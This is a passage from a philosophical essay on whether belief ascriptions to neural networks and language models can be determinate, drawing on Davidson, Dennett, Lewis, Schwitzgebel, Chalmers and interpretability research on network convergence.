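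Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a full list of the features the model uses. That seems right, but it doesn't make every entry arbitrary. Two people who describe the same city may choose different landmarks, and both can be right about where things are. We have more reason to think an entry reflects the model's own organisation if it appears in every dictionary and changes the model's behaviour in a specific way than if it appears only once. But dictionaries could also agree because all the autoencoders share a bias.

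The second doubt matters more than the first for questions about content. If we can describe the same activations as "Einstein" or as "famous German scientist", we have two candidates for what the model represents. A person can think of Einstein without thinking of him as German, so these are different thoughts, and we can't tell from the dictionary which one the model has.

### When do two networks work in the same way?

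In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a method that might show that two networks share an explanation without identifying the explanation. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. They then test whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. They measure similarity by how well a linear map turns one set of activations into the other.

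Each time a network is closer to its own variant, they score 1, and otherwise 0. They do this for both networks and add the two scores. If the networks work in the same way, each comparison should go either way about equally often, so the sum should average 1. If they work differently, each network will usually be closer to its own variant, and the sum will be near 2. The researchers define

congruity = 1 - |average sum - 1|,

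so a value near 1 means that the test can't tell the networks apart, and a value near 0 means that it easily can.

They first tried this on networks they had written by hand, so they knew how each one worked. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 once. Four algorithms sorted the list, and two relied on counting. Congruity was high between networks that used the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The method therefore detected broad similarities as well as exact matches.

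Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models used one circuit and Pythia models another for sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. If this holds more generally, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one.

Sun and Toneva's method is a practical version of what Stich's syntactic theorist hoped to do, which was to compare two aliens with each other without comparing either with herself. For the language models, however, using the method requires knowing which parts don't matter, and Sun and Toneva took this from circuits that other researchers had found. If several circuits fit equally well, as they did for XOR, the choice of circuit could affect the result. We can also learn that two networks share an interpretation without learning what that interpretation is.

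### Do networks converge?

Some researchers think that capable networks increasingly represent things in the same way, even when they are designed differently. The best-known case for this is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues. They tested whether, when a vision model gives two photographs similar activations, a language model also gives their captions similar activations. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often this was true. Huh and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model are approaching a shared representation of the world that produced the photographs and the text.

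Agreement was modest. The scores reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 would mean that all the neighbours were the same. The researchers left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a passage of text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues found a way to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same passage embedded by both models. In the best cases, the translated embedding pointed in nearly the same direction as the second model's own embedding of the passage, with a similarity of 0.92 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

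This is a little like the position of Quine's translator, who also starts without a dictionary. The matching is possible because the embeddings are arranged irregularly. A triangle with equal sides fits onto a copy of itself in six ways, so its shape alone doesn't show which corner matches which, but a triangle whose sides all have different lengths fits in only one way. With thousands of passages at different distances from one another, there may be only one good match between two models.

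But the models in the study had learned from similar kinds of human writing, often with similar methods. Their embeddings may match because of how people write about the world, not because any capable system would form the same concepts. The result gives less reason to expect a match with a system that learned from something else, such as an alien that grew up sensing magnetic fields.

Comparisons with people face the same difficulty. In *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Changde Du and colleagues (2025) asked models millions of times which of three objects was the odd one out. From the answers they recovered 66 dimensions on which the models seemed to compare 1,854 objects, and many of these dimensions were easy for people to understand. The similarities among objects were also broadly like those in human judgements. In *Large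 Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts*, Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) found limits to the resemblance. Across about 4,400 words, models agreed with people most on features that do not depend on the senses or the body, less on sensory features, and least on features that involve movement. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features.

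A good match between a model and a person narrows the choice of interpretation. If a model's state for "rabbit" stands in the same relations to its other states as a person's does, we have some reason to interpret them alike, and we would need a special reason to say that only the model is thinking about numbers. But we can still reinterpret both at once by replacing everything they represent with its proxy, as in Quine's argument, and the two structures will match as well as before. Structure is therefore better evidence that two subjects think about the same things than of what those things are.

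AlphaZero may be better evidence for convergence than any language model because it learned many human chess concepts without training on human games, though it played by the same rules as humans.

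## Can belief ascriptions be true if several interpretations fit?

Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and at 0 degrees Celsius. Both numbers are correct because they state the same fact on different scales. Davidson thought that rival interpretations of a person were like this. If he was right, several interpretations could fit Anna equally well and all be correct.

### Fahrenheit and Celsius

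In Davidson's comparison, an interpreter uses sentences such as "it will rain" to keep track of what people think, just as we use numbers to keep track of how hot things are. He gave a similar example about value: if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 show how much someone values three things, then -17, -2 and 13 show it just as well, because the second thing is still halfway between the other two.

George (2004), in *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents*, quotes Davidson's remark that the legitimate question is what is invariant, that is, what stays the same whichever interpretation we use. This is easy to answer for temperature. The objects stay the same, whatever is hotter in Fahrenheit is also hotter in Celsius, and multiplying the Celsius number by 1.8 and adding 32 gives the Fahrenheit number.

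Some rival interpretations have conversion rules too. A proxy function maps Rome to the area 100 miles south of it and back, and a formula converts between Anna's two sets of probabilities and values. But Rawling, who wrote his dissertation under Davidson, points out that rival interpretations don't in general have such a rule. Suppose that on one interpretation a man raises his hand as a signal, while on another, which fits everything else he does equally well, he is only scratching. Signaling requires an intention to communicate and some beliefs about who is watching, while scratching may require no beliefs at all. So we can't pair the attitudes on one interpretation with those on the other the way we pair degrees Fahrenheit with degrees Celsius.

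Rawling concludes that the interpretations can share only the man's dispositions to behave, not his attitudes. One such disposition is to move his hand in certain circumstances.

The comparison with measurement also fails when interpretations disagree about whether a belief is true. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) distinguishes this kind of indeterminacy from indeterminacy of reference, and considers whether both have an equivalent in measurement. The example of the alien that navigates by magnetic fields suggests that the first kind doesn't. When iron ore distorts the field, the alien is right if its state is about the field's slope and wrong if its state is about the direction of its nest, whereas changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit never makes an accurate thermometer inaccurate.

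Rawling thinks Davidson's position leads to a disastrous conclusion. If beliefs are no more than what interpreters can find, and equally good interpretations ascribe different ones, then beliefs seem to be mere posits that help us keep track of behaviour. Davidson could not accept this, since he held that beliefs and desires cause actions. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), he accepts Quine's indeterminacy but rejects other philosophers' doubts about whether there are facts about attitudes. *Measuring the Mental* also defends the comparison, arguing that indeterminacy of meaning is not just a case of several theories fitting the same data.

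Rawling's conclusion is too strong in any case. Interpretations that conflict over whether a man is signalling with his hand may still all include the belief that it is Tuesday, and the conflict is no reason to doubt that he has that belief.

### Two patterns in the same person

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) also accepted Quine's indeterminacy, but thought Davidson had made it sound too mild. He compared ascribing beliefs to finding a pattern in noisy data. For example, a picture might be made of 900 dots, with ten black dots in every row, then ten white ones, and so on, except that some dots are the wrong colour. Giving the colour of every dot would take 900 bits, but it is usually shorter to describe the stripes and list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data in full, whether or not anybody can find that description.

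Dennett argued that beliefs are real by this standard. We can easily predict that a man will duck when someone throws a brick at him, because he sees it coming and doesn't want it to hit him. Making the same prediction by tracing light from the brick through his eyes and nerves would be hopeless. Dennett contrasted this with astrology, whose practitioners also see patterns in events, but patterns that nobody has got rich by betting on.

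The standard also applies to subjects very unlike us. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid turns on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. A big enough arrangement, perhaps ten trillion cells, would work as a computer and could play chess. We could predict its next move by calculating the state of every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out what a good player would do. Dennett adds that creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns we miss. An alien's beliefs could therefore be real even if no human noticed them.

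But one set of data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who predict what a woman named Ella will do from different accounts of her beliefs and desires. Suppose each makes 100 predictions. They agree on 80 and are right about 75 of those. They disagree on the other 20, and each is right about ten, so each is right 85 times in total. If nothing shows in advance who will be right when they disagree, neither can improve by borrowing from the other, so each treats his errors as noise. Dennett held that there might be no further fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs, even if the two accounts disagreed about something as serious as whether she would kill herself.

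Dennett accepted that a brain scan taken just before she acted would favour one man's prediction over the other's. But he did not think it would show who was right about her beliefs, because anyone who used the scan would no longer be predicting from those beliefs, and both men had agreed to ignore such details for convenience.

This is not a good reason to ignore the scan when we want to know what Ella believes. If the scan showed that the states behind an action Jones calls noise also produce many of her other actions, in the way Brown's account predicts, that would be a reason to prefer Brown's account. Dennett's argument therefore depends on there being no such states, and he says it requires Fodor to be wrong that beliefs are structures in the brain. Whether a neural network has such states is partly a question for experiments like those on Othello.

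*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter standard, on which a system has a pattern only if a short computer program can translate its physical states into that pattern. This would exclude Searle's word-processing wall, since a program that matched the wall's molecules to WordStar would be enormous. But it might not rule out either Brown's or Jones's interpretation, because both translations might be short.

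Brown and Jones each predict correctly 85% of the time, but when their predictions agree, they are right in 75 cases out of 80, or 94%. Claims about Ella that appear in both accounts are more reliable than claims that appear in only one.

### Truth on every acceptable interpretation

Lewis holds that attitudes are indeterminate only where the best interpretations conflict. This suggests that an ascription is true if every acceptable interpretation makes it true, false if every one makes it false, and otherwise indeterminate. Philosophers who apply the same rule to vague words such as "tall" call it *supervaluationism*.

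A dog waits by the front door before its owner comes home. Suppose that, once we know all the facts, three interpretations are equally good: that the dog expects its owner to come in, that it expects food to come in, and that it expects the missing member of its pack to come in. Now suppose that a fourth is just as good, on which the dog expects only to hear a jingle of keys that it has learned to enjoy.

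| The dog believes that... | Owner | Food | Pack | Result with three | Keys | Result with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| something good is about to happen | yes | yes | yes | true | yes | true |
| something is about to come in | yes | yes | yes | true | no | indeterminate |
| somebody it knows is about to come in | yes | no | yes | indeterminate | no | indeterminate |
| its owner is about to come in | yes | no | no | indeterminate | no | indeterminate |

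The fourth interpretation reduces the number of true ascriptions from two to one. Adding an acceptable interpretation can never increase that number, because the interpretations that already disagreed still do.

This gives a precise sense in which a subject unlike us could have fewer determinate beliefs. A woman waiting in the same hall can tell us that she is expecting her sister, which rules out food and keys. The dog can't tell us what it expects, so more interpretations of it are likely to remain. How determinate a subject's beliefs are depends on how much the remaining interpretations agree, not on how many there are. The network that computes exclusive-or, for example, had thousands of explanations, but many of them differed only slightly.

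We also can't compare subjects just by counting the English belief ascriptions that are true of them, since an alien may have many determinate beliefs that English can't state.

An odd consequence of the rule is that an "or" statement can be true when none of its parts is. Take the statement that the dog believes its owner is coming in, or believes food is, or believes the missing pack member is. Each of the first three interpretations makes one part true, so the whole statement is true on all three, but no single part is. Supporters of the rule accept this because they think it is a fact that one of the descriptions fits, but there is no fact about which one. Anyone who rejects this needs another account of what is true when interpretations tie.

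A more serious problem arises if we accept too many interpretations. On Davidson's shifted interpretation, Anna's thoughts about Rome are about an area 100 miles to the south. If that interpretation is acceptable, "Anna believes Rome is a city" is not true on every acceptable interpretation. Similar shifts would deprive everyone of nearly all their beliefs about particular things. Lewis would exclude the shifted interpretation as less natural. Someone who agrees with Davidson can instead point out that the shift also applies to the words we use to report Anna's belief. If "Rome" refers to the area to the south both when we say it and when she does, our report is still true.

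This second answer does not help with Fido. We have good evidence that our own word "squirrel" does not cover machines, so we can't reinterpret it as "furrel" to match him. Indeterminacy of reference is fairly harmless because it affects the subject and the interpreter equally, so we can reinterpret both their words in the same way. The indeterminacy about squirrels affects only Fido, so a shared reinterpretation will not remove it.

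### Belief as a set of dispositions

A subject can also be partway to having a belief when no interpretations are tied. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and think in the ways characteristic of that belief. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous refuses to wear them, feels revolted when she sees a pair, and thinks less of a friend's taste for buying them. On this view, what goes on inside her doesn't matter as long as it supports these dispositions. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits, since a person doesn't need a particular kind of brain to be an extravert.

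On this view, an alien can share a human's belief, however different its inner workings are from ours. Schwitzgebel imagines one that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet and recoils in horror. If it goes on to act, feel and reason like a person who finds them hideous, it believes that they are hideous.

A subject may also have only some of the dispositions associated with a belief. Fido barks up the tree and waits for the squirrel, as a person who believed it was there might. But he would not be surprised to learn that the squirrel was a machine, or conclude that it must have a skeleton. Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case of believing. Once we have said what Fido would do, feel and infer, there is no hidden fact about whether he really believes that a squirrel is there. This account is more informative than Stich's early verdict that there is no answer to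 whether Fido has beliefs, because it shows in which respects Fido is like a believer.

Some questions about content remain. The word that the alien regularly uses in the presence of plaid dungarees could mean dungarees or undetached parts of dungarees, which is the same choice we faced with "gavagai". Schwitzgebel could reply that if two ascriptions go with exactly the same dispositions, they don't describe different beliefs. This is reasonable for dungarees and their parts, but it would be less convincing to someone who thinks, like Searle, that she knows which of the two she means.

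Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have experiences as part of belief, so on his view a machine without experiences is at best an in-between believer. He expects people to keep disagreeing about which machines have experiences, but also to want words for what machines will do. He therefore introduces *belief\**, which leaves experience out. Roughly, a language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it says so when asked, relies on it when writing about other things, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps doing so unless it is given evidence against it.

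In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models met these conditions for common knowledge, such as the fact about Paris, but not in general. ChatGPT 4.5's answers sometimes favored waffles over eggs and sometimes the reverse. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and then, in the same reply, cobalt. He added that the situation was changing fast, and later models may well do better.

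Schwitzgebel also imagines a nursing robot that left some pills in a drawer yesterday, and somebody has since moved them. The robot rolls to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved the pills. Saying that the robot believed* the pills were in the drawer is useful because it explains where the robot went and what it said. He thinks such ascriptions need only be good enough for the purpose at hand. A nurse does not have to know whether the robot's state is about pills or about anything that looks like a pill.

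Other purposes require more agreement among interpretations. Chalmers notes that an AI system believing that a war has occurred is very different from its having a war as its goal. If acceptable interpretations differed on which was the case, the difference would matter to someone responsible for the system's safety.

### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes language models as having *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*. A system quasi-believes that p if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing that p. The interpretation must make sense of what the system does and help predict what it will do in a wide range of cases. Interpretivists would call this a belief, but Chalmers uses the condition only to define a new term. He can therefore say that a model quasi-believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia without saying whether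 the model has a mind.

He argues that we talk to a quasi-agent tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the model in the abstract or the hardware that runs it. So if a model outputs "Canberra" in one conversation and "Sydney" in another, we may have two quasi-agents with different quasi-beliefs instead of one with inconsistent quasi-beliefs.

Quasi-belief avoids the dispute about minds but not the one about content. Fido's behaviour fits beliefs about squirrels and beliefs about furrels equally. If one good interpretation is enough for a quasi-belief, he quasi-believes that a squirrel is up the tree and that a furrel is, even when only one of these is true. If all the good interpretations have to agree, he quasi-believes only something less specific, such as that there is something up there to chase. The second version is better because it doesn't attribute conflicting quasi-beliefs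 to the dog just because an interpreter is uncertain.

It may be too easy to have a quasi-desire. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, gives the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that often turned what people typed into questions. We could say that ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about them, yet Congdon feels that a modern language model differs from it in kind, not only in degree. He thinks philosophers will eventually have to determine whether such a model has real beliefs. Dennett's standard helps distinguish the two cases. A short list of ELIZA's rules predicts its replies better than a desire to know more does, so we gain nothing by ascribing the desire. Nobody has a comparably short list that predicts a modern language model's replies.

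DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretivism ascribes too much to language models. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying that it wants to look for dust, but he thinks this explanation does not match what happens inside the machine. Humans evolved to infer each other's mental states from what they do and say, and fluent text triggers this ability even when it comes from a system with a very different structure. DeVita connects this with trust, citing evidence that people are more likely to take advice from AI systems they perceive as intelligent, and that they see more agency in a chatbot after as few as three exposures to its output.

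DeVita does not think that the prefix "quasi-" solves the problem. He considers explanations in terms of quasi-beliefs hollow, because they are psychological in name only and could miss states of the system that have no counterpart in human psychology. The charge of hollowness seems unfair if quasi-beliefs predict what a model will do, since Chalmers introduced them only for that purpose. But DeVita is right that a system's behaviour may fit a familiar description while its inner workings require a different one.

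His alternative is a *cognitive graph*, which shows how a system gets from a question to an answer. In a K-state, the counterpart of knowledge, the system compares the possible answers with its store of information and outputs a single true one. A B-state, the counterpart of belief, adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. Asked about the colour of the sky, a system in a B-state might give "blue" the highest certainty. A D-state, the counterpart of desire, ranks the possible answers by how well they serve some goal.

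DeVita leaves it to experimenters to find such states in actual systems, and they would have to decide what the possible answers are about. A model that answers "blue" may be selecting among colours that the sky could have, or among words that people use for it, and the same graph fits both. Experimenters who use cognitive graphs instead of the word "belief" therefore still have to choose what the graphs contain.
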